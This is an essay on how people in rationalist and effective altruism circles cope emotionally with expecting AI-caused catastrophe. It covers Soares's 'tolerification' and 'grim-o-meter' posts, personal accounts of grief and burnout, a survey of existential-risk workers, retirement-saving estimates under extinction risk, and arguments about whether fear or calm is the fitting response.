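The litany ends with the claim that people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it. Soares similarly writes that acknowledging an unacceptable world won't kill you, since the world is already that unacceptable. This doesn't follow. A man whose wife had an affair ten years ago has lived with the affair but not with knowing about it, and the knowledge might end his marriage. Whether people can survive facing a fact is a psychological question, and some can't. One critic answered the litany's last line by citing the 6,069 suicides registered in England and Wales in 2023, while allowing that false beliefs may have contributed to some of them.

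Others defend the litany as a resolution, something people say to help make it true. One man wrote that it helped him accept that his partner of six years was leaving because she was a lesbian, after he had spent weeks looking for reasons to doubt her. That is a fair use of the litany, but it fits AI less well because nobody is already enduring human extinction. At most, people are already enduring the danger, mostly by not thinking about it.

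Before the exercise begins, Soares warns that he is assuming a resilient reader, and he suggests that anyone whom it might currently harm to acknowledge the difficulties in their own life should consider skipping the rest. Yudkowsky gives no such warning, and he goes too far in writing that picturing the world you fear will do no harm if it isn't real. Another critic of the litany argued that the thoughts people avoid are especially likely to be ones they can't handle, because that is why they learned to avoid them. If so, the exercise leads people straight to the thoughts most likely to hurt them, and Soares's note leaves them to judge whether they are up to it. They could at least start with something smaller. One of Ruby's readers noted that a therapist whose patient feared both spiders and the death of everyone might well begin with the spiders.

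The claim that people miss useful actions when they explain things away is partly a matter of logic. If Dave thinks his skills were fine, he has no reason to improve them. How much this harms people in practice depends on whether they could have done anything useful, and the accountant couldn't have done much.

Soares bases his claim about resolve on his own experience. He writes that tolerification is toxic to motivation "in me" and invites readers to see whether they feel the same. Introspection can't show how common his reaction is.

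Soares's history makes his own case harder to interpret. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), written the year before he began the series on guilt, he explained that he had convinced his gut of a hard 15-year countdown to an AI disaster. His considered view was that the disaster was one possibility among many, that the timescale was decades, and that nothing much might change before he died. But the countdown made him work harder. He has since disowned the essay and says that people can get all the same benefits without deceiving themselves. He may be right, but for a while his drive came partly from a darker picture than the one he believed, so alarm may have supplied some of the motivation that he later credited to honesty.

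### When the comforting explanation is true

Suppose the interviewers really were biased against Dave. Two years later the firm settles a discrimination case, and its records show that managers marked down every applicant like him. Dave had felt an urge to explain his failure, and his explanation took the pressure off him, so it fits Soares's description of tolerification, but it was also correct. If he had refused to believe it, he might have spent two years practising a skill he already had.

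Soares describes tolerification by the impulse behind an explanation and the relief that follows, but neither shows whether the explanation is true. Ruby's rule is that you can legitimately change a feeling by making your beliefs more accurate or by changing the world, but not by making your beliefs less accurate or by turning your attention away so that you handle the problem worse. This seems right, but it doesn't help Dave much. A false comforting belief looks just like a true one to him, so he can't apply the rule until he knows whether his belief is true.

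He can do some checking, though, such as asking himself whether he would have called the questions stupid if he had got the job. A friend in the same field could give him a practice interview, or he could apply to a firm whose staff mark written tests without seeing the names. He can also use the "what if" exercise as Yudkowsky intended, by working out what he would do if he lacked the skill. He would then have less need for the interviewers to be biased and could look at the evidence more evenly. If he avoids all of this, he has some reason to think he is only comforting himself.

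These checks work for Dave and the fox because facts could prove them wrong; somebody could taste the grapes, for example. But no test will show whether Carol has done her part or whether Alice is right about how much a life matters. Soares uses "tolerification" for both factual and moral excuses, and someone accused of the moral kind has no way to clear herself, which is a good reason to apply the word mainly to yourself.

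Some of the reassuring arguments about AI may be right. If people treat relief as a warning sign, they will probably examine hopeful evidence harder than gloomy evidence, and even a modest bias adds up. Suppose someone starts at even odds of catastrophe, then comes across ten findings that should each double the odds and ten that should each halve them. She should end at even odds. If she needs two hopeful findings to offset one gloomy one, she ends at odds of 32 to 1, or about a 97% chance of catastrophe.

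Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky recommends this. Yudkowsky tells people to weigh the evidence on both sides fairly, even when a frightening idea seems unlikely. But a community that admires people for facing bad news may be much quicker to spot wishful thinking than unwarranted pessimism.

Pessimism can also be comforting. Ruby reports feeling tempted to raise p(doom) because certainty is easier to live with than doubt, and suspects that bad news hurts less if you already expect the worst. By Soares's standard, saying "we are certainly doomed" could therefore be tolerification, since it excuses the speaker from trying. Ruby resists the temptation, but still wonders whether the chance of a good outcome is 3% or 5%.

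One reader thought that all this effort to keep believing in doom sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, and suggested that Ruby spend up to five minutes in private making the best case that p(doom) is close to zero. Diagnosing a stranger from a blog post isn't worth much, but the suggestion is good. It applies the "what if" exercise to the possibility of having been wrong about doom. Someone who can picture the end of the world in detail but can't picture that possibility should probably practise doing so.

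### Eight ways to feel better

In *The 8 Techniques to Tolerify the Dark World*, Adam Shimi, who also writes on LessWrong, poses as a self-help author. He recommends positive thinking, sarcasm, escaping into books and games, persuading yourself that you are tired, staying busy, armchair philosophy, and raging alongside victims of discrimination before returning to your comfortable life. His eighth technique is writing against tolerification, which lets you attack people's excuses instead of looking at the world. He warns that readers who try the techniques only briefly might see the dark world more clearly, or even do something about it.

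A commenter expected the post to do more harm than good. The commenter wrote that Shimi had listed ordinary coping mechanisms and called them bad because people use them instead of fixing anything, and that this would make people ashamed of getting by without helping them do anything else. Shimi welcomed the criticism. He explained that he had written the piece, half joking, out of frustration with his own coping mechanisms, and he could see how a reader might feel mocked. He said the value was perhaps in writing it rather than in anyone else reading it.

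The commenter has a point, and it applies to Soares as well. Shimi's list includes resting, thinking, keeping busy and sympathising with friends, so almost anything a person does on an ordinary day could count as tolerification. A reader who took the list to heart would have several new things to feel guilty about, which would work against the aim of the series the idea comes from, getting rid of guilt.

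It would help to use "tolerification" only for explanations, not for rest. A woman worn out by the news can go to bed early or watch a film without deciding that the news is fine. The villagers in Soares's dragon story learned something similar when they lost fifty people in the year they worked until they collapsed, and two in the year after they started eating properly and making shovels.

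## What the belief costs the people who hold it

Soares's case for facing a bad world assumes that people can bear it. Some people in the rationality and effective altruism communities have now faced it for years, and a few have written about how it affected them. They describe grief, fear, loneliness, guilt and a loss of interest in ordinary plans. People who feel fine seldom write essays about it, so these accounts show that the belief can have these effects, but not how often it does.

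### Grief and fear

One mother who works in effective altruism wrote in 2025 about the possibility that her young son won't grow up. In the abstract, she thinks of AI risk as what the universe might lose over trillions of years, but her feelings are mostly about him. She cried over a detailed forecast of the next few years of AI. Around that time, a friend's spouse got an illness with a 1% chance of being fatal. The news upset her deeply, yet she wasn't confident that humanity had even a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI.

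A person who holds this belief may grieve in advance, as a dying patient's family does, but without a diagnosis or neighbours who bring food. Her grief is based on a probability that many of her neighbours would dispute. She may worry that she will break down if she thinks too hard about what she expects, so she tries to learn how large the danger is without making herself feel all of it.

A friend consoled her by pointing out that AI raises her son's *expected* lifespan. That can be true even if AI makes him less likely to reach adulthood, which was her original worry. Suppose a boy would otherwise live another 80 years. A 20% chance of dying in childhood takes at most 16 years off the average, and a 10% chance that new medicine gives him an extra 200 years adds 20. She still found the thought surprisingly reassuring.

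A father who lectures on global catastrophes told her that he thinks about this every day and that it doesn't bother him much. His two-year-old son started life in intensive care with worse odds and is now healthy. The father also said he used to be very anxious and stopped worrying years ago, so his calm may have little to do with his view of AI.

In *no one in my org puts money in their pension* (2024), a Londoner who posts as tobyj describes how he gradually became frightened. On a country walk in 2017, an AI researcher told him that machines would soon be able to do anything a human can, and he didn't really believe it. The next summer he listened to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* while cycling round a park, but was more worried about sunburn. By February 2023 he was waking most mornings with a vague sense of doom, and looking out over the rooftops of East London he pictured swarms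 of drones coming to kill everyone.

He says other things may have contributed to his fear. It was the middle of winter, he has always tended to be anxious, and he hadn't yet found funding for the project he lived on. A month later a friend asked for his probability of doom, and he said maybe 20%. That is slightly below the median answer at the Summit on Existential Security, where presumably not everyone was as frightened as he was. How frightened someone is seems to depend on a good deal besides the probability they give.

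The mother's friends differ in much the same way. One had a couple of months of low mood when AI progressed faster than they expected. Another compares his life to crossing a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but now and then he looks down. He is cheerful by temperament, so he feels something closer to vertigo than to misery.

### Being alone with it

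In the spring of 2021, tobyj had dinner with a miserable machine learning PhD student. Nobody in the student's lab took the danger from AI seriously, and he felt lonely and a bit crazy. A year later he had quit the PhD and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him.

The belief alone can't have made tobyj miserable, because it hadn't changed. The cause may have been the lab or, as he suspected at the time, the lockdown.

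Telling people about the fear can help. At Easter 2023, tobyj explained his fears to his parents, aunts, uncles and cousins after lunch. They looked concerned and perhaps a little confused, but he was relieved. He had kept his troubles to himself since childhood, and he found the end of the world easier to bring up than his worries about his career.

Some people don't have this option. A therapist who ran a workshop in 2024 for people working on catastrophic risks said that some can't discuss their work because it is confidential, while others keep quiet to avoid frightening their families. The mother had also heard from people who sympathise both with those who take the danger seriously and with those who don't, and who feel that everyone else has a tribe.

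Finding people who agree about the danger doesn't always solve the problem, because they may disagree about what to do. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, discussed this in a 2026 podcast episode. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, had spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. Some of their clients could no longer relate to close friends because they disagreed about timelines, or about whether it is acceptable to work on safety at an AI company. It's hard to set that second disagreement aside if you think your friend's job makes extinction more likely.

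### Guilt at resting

Rodriguez says that she herself struggles to rest. She feels guilty about spending an evening on board games instead of on reducing the risk of extinction. She accepts that people need rest to work well, but she still feels guilty. When she looked for other reasons why she struggles to rest, she found some that embarrassed her. She wants people to admire how hard she works, and she is attached to the idea that she might be one of the few who can make a difference.

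The guilt can start with a calculation. Someone who believes that an hour of her work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion can multiply that by eight billion people and conclude that every 125 hours of work saves a life. Nobody knows the real figure to within a factor of a thousand, and the calculation assumes that her sixtieth hour in a week is as useful as her tenth. But if she accepts it, she has no point at which to stop, unlike a nurse, who can go home at the end of a shift because another nurse takes over.

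One man who helped build the effective altruism movement took this kind of reasoning much further, as he described in 2022. He had read an article that proposed dead children as a unit of currency. If $800 saves a child's life, an $800 laptop costs one dead child. He was young and had more time than money, so he calculated in hours instead of dollars. He estimated that he could raise $800 in about the length of a film, and concluded that watching one made him a murderer.

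He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends. He gave up making art, seeing old friends, wearing bright clothes, phoning his mother and hoping to become a father. He took a drug to stay awake and sprinted up hills every morning. When he started to tire, he allowed himself some of his old pleasures again, but only to keep himself able to work. While dancing beside a lake in Oakland, he wondered how to make the dancing useful.

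The pleasures no longer worked. He spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses, and at his worst he wanted to die. He tried therapy, medication, exercise and meditation but feared they might succeed, because if he recovered he would have to go back to treating himself as an instrument.

He blames a philosophical mistake, the assumption that something outside him demanded his help and would make him a bad person if he held anything back. When he looked for the source of this demand, he found only his own wish for other people to flourish, alongside his wishes to love people and make music.

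A reader pointed out that the writer had also had a mysterious gut illness. The writer replied that the burnout and depression came about nine months before it. Another reader thought the writer had been right the first time, since his own joys matter no more than a stranger's, and that he could justify enjoying himself only as a way to keep going. This view has a serious moral argument behind it, but the writer had already tried living that way, and he lost the will to live during that period.

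His story is better evidence about total devotion than about fear of AI. His devotion began with a calculation about children who were already dying, and he cared about farm animals as well as the far future. But people can apply the same calculation to extinction, where the numbers are much larger. The two colleagues who suggested that he develop "Terminator-like focus" both worked on AI safety.

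### When ordinary plans lose their point

A LessWrong essayist divides what people call doom into seven layers and calls the outermost one existential ennui. If machines learned to paint, compose and give advice better than anyone, and were also better company, no human desire would be best satisfied by another human. Everybody might be alive, and the AI might be kind and generous, but people would have to live with being inferior to it, possibly alone. The essayist mentions a novella in which a superintelligence creates new friends for each person, presumably because people would resent watching it outdo them all day.

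The essayist thinks that people who stop believing in one kind of doom tend to move their anxiety to another. If so, someone who becomes convinced that AI won't kill her may start worrying that it will make her pointless. The essayist offers no data for this, but it fits with Rodriguez's remark that even the best case scares her, because the world might change beyond recognition within a few years.

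Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, but people still enjoy playing one another. That is some reason to think people can enjoy an activity even when machines do it better. This is less comforting to a student who hopes to earn a living writing film scores, or to anyone whose main satisfaction comes from being needed.

One of the mother's acquaintances finds it hard to make ordinary decisions about the future. Parents used to know roughly what the stages of a child's life would look like, but this person no longer does. The acquaintance may care about those decisions as much as ever but can't picture the options.

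### How much less to save for retirement

The title of tobyj's essay comes from a conversation at a party in the summer of 2022. A cheerful researcher who worked on making advanced AI share human values told tobyj that nobody at his own workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. This is one person's account of one workplace, and several readers replied that they were still saving. Another reader, who had just seen a week of impressive AI announcements, regretted putting any money into a pension.

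A 30-year-old woman who plans to retire at 65 might save 15% of her pay if she were sure the world would carry on. If the chance of catastrophe is *h* every year, her chance of surviving the next 35 years is *p* = (1 − *h*)³⁵, ignoring other causes of death. If a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor, a common simplification in economics, the ratio of her saving to her spending should shrink in proportion to *p*. The ratio is 15 to 85 when *p* = 1, so she should save 15*p* / (15*p* + 85) of her pay.

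| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of reaching 65 | Share of pay to save |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 70% | 11.0% |
| 2% | 49% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 17% | 2.8% |

The model is crude, and someone who especially dreads being poor at 80 should cut less than it implies. But it suggests that even alarming beliefs justify fairly modest changes. If tobyj's 20% covered the whole period until she retires, she should save about 12% instead of 15%.

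The host of a June 2023 event on AI governance asked guests to stick notes on a graph. Guests in the second-largest cluster put the chance of catastrophe at around 75%, with human-level AI about seven years away. Someone who held that view should still save about 4%, assuming the danger passes if they survive it.

People can have good reasons to save less than that. A pension is mainly useful in a future that resembles the present, and if AI makes everyone rich, she won't need one. If that happens in half of the futures in which she survives, and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, she should save about 6% of her pay instead of 11%. She may also have a better use for the money now, such as supporting herself while she does unpaid work on the problem.

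Some reasons for not saving for retirement have less to do with the odds of catastrophe. If nobody else in the office pays into a pension, paying into one may feel like admitting that you don't believe in the work. And someone who wakes every morning feeling that there is no future won't much want to fill in pension forms.

The mistake is also expensive. If she earns £40,000 and cuts her saving from 15% to 3%, she saves £4,800 less a year. At a return of 3% above inflation, she would reach 65 with about £290,000 less in today's money. One of tobyj's readers argued that the choice is less stark, at least for Americans, because they can withdraw money early from some retirement accounts and creditors often can't touch what's in them.

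### Children, education and careers

The belief gives people two reasons not to have children: the child might die young, and the parents might be needed elsewhere. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would leave a newborn with about an 83% chance of reaching 18, before counting ordinary dangers. Any parent would find that horrifying, but it doesn't follow that the child would be better off never having lived. One mother sometimes steadies herself by remembering how happy her son is, and that it's good he has been alive at all.

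Rodriguez struggled more with the second reason. Part of her thought the most moral thing she could do was work 80 hours a week, and she had to grieve for that life before she could choose motherhood. The therapists she interviewed said many of their clients have trouble with similar decisions, including how much to save, where to live and whether to stay in a job they dislike. In each case, the clients have to decide how much of their lives they may keep for themselves.

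The chance of extinction probably matters less to decisions about education than people expect. Even if the risk is 2% a year, there is about an 89% chance that humanity will survive the six years a student needs to finish a medical degree. She has more reason to ask what doctors will be doing by then. Her answer would depend on how quickly she expects AI to advance, and she would have to ask the same question even if she expected AI to be perfectly safe.

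Some people avoid the problem, but others change their lives to work on it. In 2023, fear of AI led tobyj to reconsider his career, and by June he was introducing speakers on AI governance to about 70 people. Others regret the change. One person who had reorganised their life around effective altruism said they had been a better person and had a better life before. They also thought organisations in the movement often had only a rough idea of whether their work did any good.

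### What the survey found

For the podcast episode, a team led by Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the number of respondents as about 80, but the number who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

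The survey asked how psychologically hard the work was, in what ways, and what had helped. The median respondent ticked six difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off from work, at 68%, followed by impostor syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for one's position) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56%, and anxiety or worry at 54%. Fewer people ticked loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), or relationship difficulties (28%). Only 22% ticked fear of death, their own or somebody else's.

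Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But 52% said their difficulties at least moderately harmed their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. This is a concern for anyone who adopts the dark-world stance to get something done.

Most of this could describe people in any demanding job. Without asking another group, such as young lawyers, the same questions, it's hard to know how much of the burnout comes from thinking about extinction. Some respondents worked on factory farming or on building the effective altruism community, so the survey isn't only about people who expect a catastrophe. It also leaves out people who believe in the danger but do something else for a living.

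The sample is also a problem. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about struggling, which would inflate the figures, but the sample also leaves out people who have already quit, which would lower them. Even a perfectly random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for a figure near 50%.

The therapists report that their clients often begin with a kind of high, then settle into a low-grade state of emergency in which they check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. Over the years this can turn into burnout, often with bursts of frantic work followed by collapse. Some clients become hopeless when they realise the problem is harder than they thought. The therapist who ran the 2024 workshop added that the work gives people little feedback, so they may never find out whether they helped. All of these reports describe people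 who sought help, so they leave out anyone who is coping well.

Greenberg thinks the survey supports his view that constant fear is a bad way to get work done. Of the things they had tried, respondents were most likely to describe therapy, medication and talking to friends or family as helpful.

### What people gain

A couple of respondents complained that the survey let them say how much the work had harmed their mental health but not that it had helped. One person's biggest problem had been hopelessness, and starting work had largely cured it. Others said their anxiety fell once they were doing something, however small.

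Rodriguez was excited when she first came to believe in existential risk. She felt she had learned something true and important, that few people were working on it, and that she could help. The ideas were also interesting, like good science fiction. She finds this slightly awkward to admit, but her therapists told her it's common.

The therapist at the 2024 workshop rarely meets a client in effective altruism who feels directionless, which was a common complaint among other clients. People working on these risks tend to find the work absorbing, and they have colleagues who care about the same thing. For many people, that closeness does much to make the belief bearable, though it can do serious harm in a group that cuts itself off.

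The belief can also make people pay more attention to the present. The father who lectures on catastrophes thinks it has made him more grateful for every moment with his son. A LessWrong writer who lives among people trying to save the world suggests that they work as hard as they can, in case it matters, while also treating the next few decades as possibly their last. In practice, that means more game nights and long conversations in the kitchen.

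Most of these benefits go to people who work on the problem and know others who do. The accountant with the four-year-old daughter would get the fear without the colleagues or the sense of purpose. The PhD student was even worse off, since he spent his days among people who knew the technology well and thought his fears were science fiction.

By September 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put talk of extinction in the headlines, two anxiety therapists with no connection to these communities had told CBS News that more of their clients were worried about AI (*How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?*, 2026). The same report cites surveys in which the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. But the students CBS News interviewed talked about privacy and how much people rely on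 AI, and one of the therapists thought much of the anxiety came from uncertainty about jobs.

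## Separating one's mood from the state of the world

At times, the mother who cried over a forecast and the Londoner who woke with a sense of doom felt about as bad as they thought the world was. Soares doesn't think anyone has to live like this. In the rest of his "dark world" posts, which he published as So8res, he tries to teach readers to keep a bleak view of the world without letting it determine their mood.

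Partway through the ten posts, he guessed that his readers pictured him as a brooding man who went around all day with his jaw set. He told them this was understandable but silly, and that he could want the world to be very different while also being playful, curious and relaxed.

### The grim-o-meter

In "Detach the grim-o-meter", Soares says many people have an inner gauge that sets their mood by how bad things are, and they try to keep it accurate. When they hear that they might fail a class, they get a bit grimmer, which helps them study. When they hear about an earthquake in Nepal, they get grimmer again, and they may feel guilty if the feeling fades too soon. He thinks they are copying stories, such as films in which a detective looking for a kidnapped child gets grimmer as the danger grows and relaxes only after the rescue. The detective only has to stay grim for a two-hour film, but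 the world will still be in trouble when most viewers die.

Soares jokes that the mood gauge has seven settings, or twelve on a good day, and that nobody can sensibly connect it to billions of lives and the whole human future. If the gauge measures how bad the world is in absolute terms, it will stay at the maximum until humanity is safe. If you rescale it to the range of conditions you expect in your lifetime, it will swing with events like a fall in Chinese demand, which probably have little to do with your day.

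A mood can help someone decide what to do next only if it differs between situations that call for different choices. Suppose a woman feels equally grim on evenings when she should finish a report and on evenings when she should go to bed. Feeling grim then doesn't help her choose between them. If she rescaled her mood to respond to smaller changes in the world, it would vary more, but it would vary with things like the Chinese economy, which has no bearing on whether she needs sleep.

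Soares therefore wants people to keep the gauge but connect it to their immediate situation. They should get grimmer when their work gets harder and they need to buckle down, and less grim when they have a chance to rest. He says you could look at the horrors of the world, fill up with cold resolve and then have a very pleasant picnic, although he admits this would be a little weird.

World news sometimes affects what a person should do next. A researcher who learns that the safety technique she relies on has failed should probably cancel her weekend plans. Soares's rule allows for this, because her own work has become harder. But almost nothing the accountant with the four-year-old daughter could read about AI would change what she should do the next day.

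One LessWrong essayist thinks despair is a sign that you have been gathering important evidence without acknowledging it, and that you should now change your plans. A reader replied that his despair usually came from facts he already knew, and that low blood sugar might explain why the same fact looked so much worse than it had the day before. Both surely happen. Someone who has spent months ignoring signs that her project is failing may learn a lot from an evening of despair, but someone who has thought about extinction every day for five years is unlikely to have overlooked it.

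*Guilt that doesn't track performance* describes people who feel guilty however much they do, because their work has no natural end. It recommends that they create endings through fixed hours, defined projects and small rituals for finishing them.

### Bad options and bad news

Soares's ten posts begin with "Being unable to despair", and the rest partly explain how anyone could manage that. *Guises of Despair* (Han-Pile, 2025) describes despair as what happens when a person can't stop wanting something she values greatly but is convinced she can't have. This suggests that she could escape despair by losing either the desire or the conviction. Soares rejects giving up the desire, and if the evidence is bad enough, she can't honestly give up the conviction. He needs some way for people to keep wanting a good future, believe they probably won't get it, and still not despair.

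Part of Soares's answer is in "Choose without suffering", which describes Eve, a service worker already on shaky ground with her manager. The manager tells her without warning that she must get up at 5am the next morning to staff an event several hours' drive away, or lose her job. Soares expects her to complain all evening and spend much of it persuading herself either that getting up early won't be so bad or that her manager is a terrible person. He thinks people do this because they judge their options against a standard of what is acceptable, and when no option meets it, they can't act until they lower the standard or get angry.

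He thinks Eve's frustration can be useful. It may push her to look for a third option, and other people may help if they see that she is upset. So she should look for a way out, ask for help and cheat if she can. Once she is sure there are only two options, she should compare them with each other instead of with the evening she wanted. She would then set her alarm and go to bed.

Soares uses the same trick on extreme poverty. He imagines choosing between helping three people, trying to influence politics and funding medical research, knowing that at least a million people will die of preventable diseases whichever he chooses. If this were a puzzle about an imaginary world, he would pick the option that saves the most lives without complaining that every option is bad. He then tries to treat the real choice the same way.

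This seems right about how to choose, but it's less clear that the suffering stops once you have chosen, since Eve still has to get up at 5am. People also can't easily tell when they have run out of options, and someone who has trained herself to accept bad choices calmly may stop looking too soon. Perhaps a colleague would have swapped shifts with Eve.

"Simply locate yourself" is about bad news instead of bad options. Soares asks you to imagine a bet on a fair ten-sided die, where you win $1 million on nine of the numbers and lose $10,000 on the other. The bet is worth $899,000 on average, so you take it, and you lose. You probably feel sick, and part of you wants to change the past.

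In Soares's second version, a machine makes ten copies of you while you sleep and sends them to ten planets. Nine will wake up in blue rooms with an extra $1 million each, and one in a red room with $10,000 less. You open your eyes and the walls are red. Soares thinks you might now just nod and conclude that you are the one in the red room. He says the two versions are more or less the same bet, so you should take all bad news the second way, as information about where you are. One reader compared this to chess, where the best move depends on the current position, not on how you got there.

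But the two bets aren't quite the same. In the second, nine people very much like you really are rich, and that may be why the red walls are easier to bear. If the comfort comes from them, then someone who applies the method to human extinction is consoling herself with other worlds in which humanity survives. That looks a lot like tolerification, unless she has good reason to think those worlds exist. Soares's approach doesn't have to depend on them. He also asks readers to imagine that they have just arrived in their own lives, when things were already going badly. A new arrival has no past to regret and would presumably start by looking for something useful to do, though Soares adds that she might also make sure to have a good time.

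The last post, "Dark, not colorless", is mostly about friends of Soares who mistook hopelessness for meaninglessness, but it also suggests another reason not to be grim all the time. He reminds readers that children are laughing, that somebody is making their first close friend in ten years, and that people do a billion kind things a day. No single mood could reflect the state of the whole world, because it would have to reflect all of this as well.

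### Fear over years of work

Greenberg reaches a similar conclusion about fear, but he bases it on the body's limits. He told 80,000 Hours that hypervigilance, or constantly watching for danger, prepares people to take drastic action, which is useful if something is about to attack them. People who stay in that state for years damage their health (it can even disrupt digestion) and don't get more done. He gives the example of Olympic athletes, who rest and vary their training even if they care only about winning, because running at top speed all the time would injure them.

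Rodriguez still felt drawn to the idea that great fear is the correct response to great danger. Greenberg answered with a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns. If you had a magic dial that controlled how afraid you felt, where would you set it? Burns had found that some patients resist therapy because they think the therapist wants to reduce their fear to zero, which seems wrong to them. Rodriguez saw at once that she would turn hers way down, though not all the way.

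Greenberg also thinks that people keep their own fear going by checking the news. He has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. The friend studies the weather reports before every flight and cancels if they look doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather obsessively and travel on perfect days. Rodriguez pointed out that, unlike flying, existential risks may really be dangerous, but she agreed that reading every update about AI makes nobody safer. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and he often doesn't think even that one is worth reading. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, people who check a frightening article are only reminded of a danger they already knew about.

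That number is a guess, and an analogy with athletes isn't evidence about office workers. Two years is a very long time to sprint, though, even for a researcher who thinks she is in an emergency and has only that long to prevent a catastrophe. An athlete whose race is two years away still takes days off, and the researcher probably needs to think more clearly than the athlete does. Greenberg's argument would be weaker if the researcher had two weeks.

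### Three other ways to live with it

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby doesn't try to separate mood from the state of the world. The essay compares expecting doom to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that the illness also affects you, everyone else you love and everyone they love. Ruby thinks it's appropriate to feel awful about this, but a mistake to treat the feeling as an emergency that you have to end. Ruby calls this mistake Struggling and recommends Acceptance instead.

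The approach borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy and dialectical behaviour therapy, both of which teach patients to make room for painful feelings. Ruby stresses that accepting the feeling doesn't mean accepting the state of the world, which people should still try to change. People can feel several things at once, so Ruby still enjoys good meals, exhilarating drives and time with a baby daughter. Thoughts of doom sometimes make these a bit worse, but the thoughts are more likely to fade into the background if Ruby doesn't fight them.

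Soares and Ruby would probably give the accountant similar advice about her Saturday, since both want her to enjoy it. They differ about what she should do if she feels sad on the way to the park. Soares would see little use in a sadness that depends on the fate of the world, whereas Ruby would let her be sad and go anyway. Ruby's advice seems easier to follow because it doesn't require her to control the feeling. It may also hurt more, because Ruby thinks there is probably an ideal amount of time to spend looking at doom, that nearly everyone spends too little, and that people should rather spend too much, even if it makes their own lives somewhat worse.

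Yudkowsky has described how he stays sane, though he warns that he doesn't expect his methods to help anybody. He dislikes drama, remembers that the end of the world isn't about him, and treats staying sane as something he decided to do. The first two might help someone who secretly sees themselves as a tragic hero. The third is harder to use, since most people who are breaking down would already have decided not to if they could.

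One of his readers said that his own anxiety probably had nothing to do with being dramatic. He used to read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, before bed, and he slept badly. He didn't realize the two might be connected until his girlfriend suggested it. He stopped reading the book and slept fine, which helped him more than any change in his philosophy would have. He kept working on AI safety and only needed to avoid the subject at bedtime.

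A writer on the EA Forum claims to have gone further than any of them. The writer says a person can be certain of doom, believe that nothing they do will matter, and still be at peace and work hard to prevent it. People enjoy survival games and try their best at them, even though the enemies get stronger until the player dies. The writer suggests no longer wanting the doom to go away or clinging to hopeful possibilities, while still directing your conscious reasoning at preventing it. The writer thinks meditation helped, but admits to explaining poorly how it did.

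*On Hope and Despair (Part I)* distinguishes hoping for something, which means wanting it and thinking it has some chance, from being hopeful, which means feeling good about that chance. A person can therefore hope for something while despairing of getting it. The EA Forum writer wants to give up being hopeful, and the craving that goes with it, but keeps a plan that makes sense only if the outcome is still worth pursuing. The writer was describing how things felt that day and allowed that it might be a fluke, so the account is poor evidence of how anyone would feel after a year.

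People may need different methods. *The virtue of determination* is by a reader who got little motivation from the desperation, recklessness and defiance that Soares praises at the end of his series. Determination worked much better for this reader, helped by the thought of trillions of future people looking back at us.

### Whether calm is fitting

Calmness is weak evidence that someone hasn't understood existential risk, since people who give similar odds of catastrophe differ so much in how frightened they are. Many people will feel that something is wrong with a man who expects everyone to die and then enjoys a picnic, and may suspect that he hasn't taken the danger in. Sometimes they will be right. When tobyj cycled round a park listening to *Superintelligence* and worrying about sunburn, he was calm because he hadn't yet taken the argument in. But the father who lectures on catastrophes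 thinks about the danger every day and is calm too.

Others may agree that he understands and still think he shouldn't be calm. Philosophers distinguish between whether an emotion is fitting and whether it is useful. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, grief when there has been a loss, and anger when somebody has done wrong. An emotion is useful when it does some good. A hiker's fear of a bear she meets is fitting, but she would be better off without it if it makes her panic and run, because the bear may chase her.

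The philosopher Amia Srinivasan applies this distinction to politics in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018). People often tell victims of injustice not to get angry, because anger will only alienate those who might have helped them. Srinivasan replies that even if this is true, it doesn't show that the anger is inappropriate. Someone who gets angry about an injustice appreciates how bad it is, much as someone moved by a painting appreciates its beauty, and that appreciation can be worth something even when nothing good comes of it. A victim may therefore have to choose between responding fittingly and protecting her own interests. Srinivasan considers having to make that choice a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice.

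Fear of extinction seems to work in the same way. Soares and Greenberg mostly argue that constant grimness and fear are *useless*, and the magic dial asks only how much fear you would choose to feel. Even if they are right, grimness might still be the fitting response. The community's own principles point this way too. According to LessWrong's summary of Yudkowsky's essays, *Rationality*, strong emotions can be rational, and a rational belief that something good has happened leads to rational happiness. A rational belief that something terrible is likely should then lead to rational dread. (The same summary adds that your emotions shouldn't change your beliefs about events that don't depend on them. This gives Soares a different argument, since people in a very dark mood tend to expect the worst about everything.)

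The objection that calm people are failing to respond fittingly would also apply to miserable people, because nobody can feel grief in proportion to the deaths that already happen, let alone to extinction. If one stranger's death merited a week of grief, the 150,000 deaths each day would merit almost 2,900 years of it.

This doesn't excuse feeling nothing, but an emotion can be fitting without being required at every moment. Greenberg points out that a few days after someone you love dies, you may eat breakfast without thinking about the death, and then be overcome with sadness in the afternoon. The breakfast doesn't mean you didn't love them. It seems enough to feel something like grief or dread, at least some of the time, when you think about what might happen.

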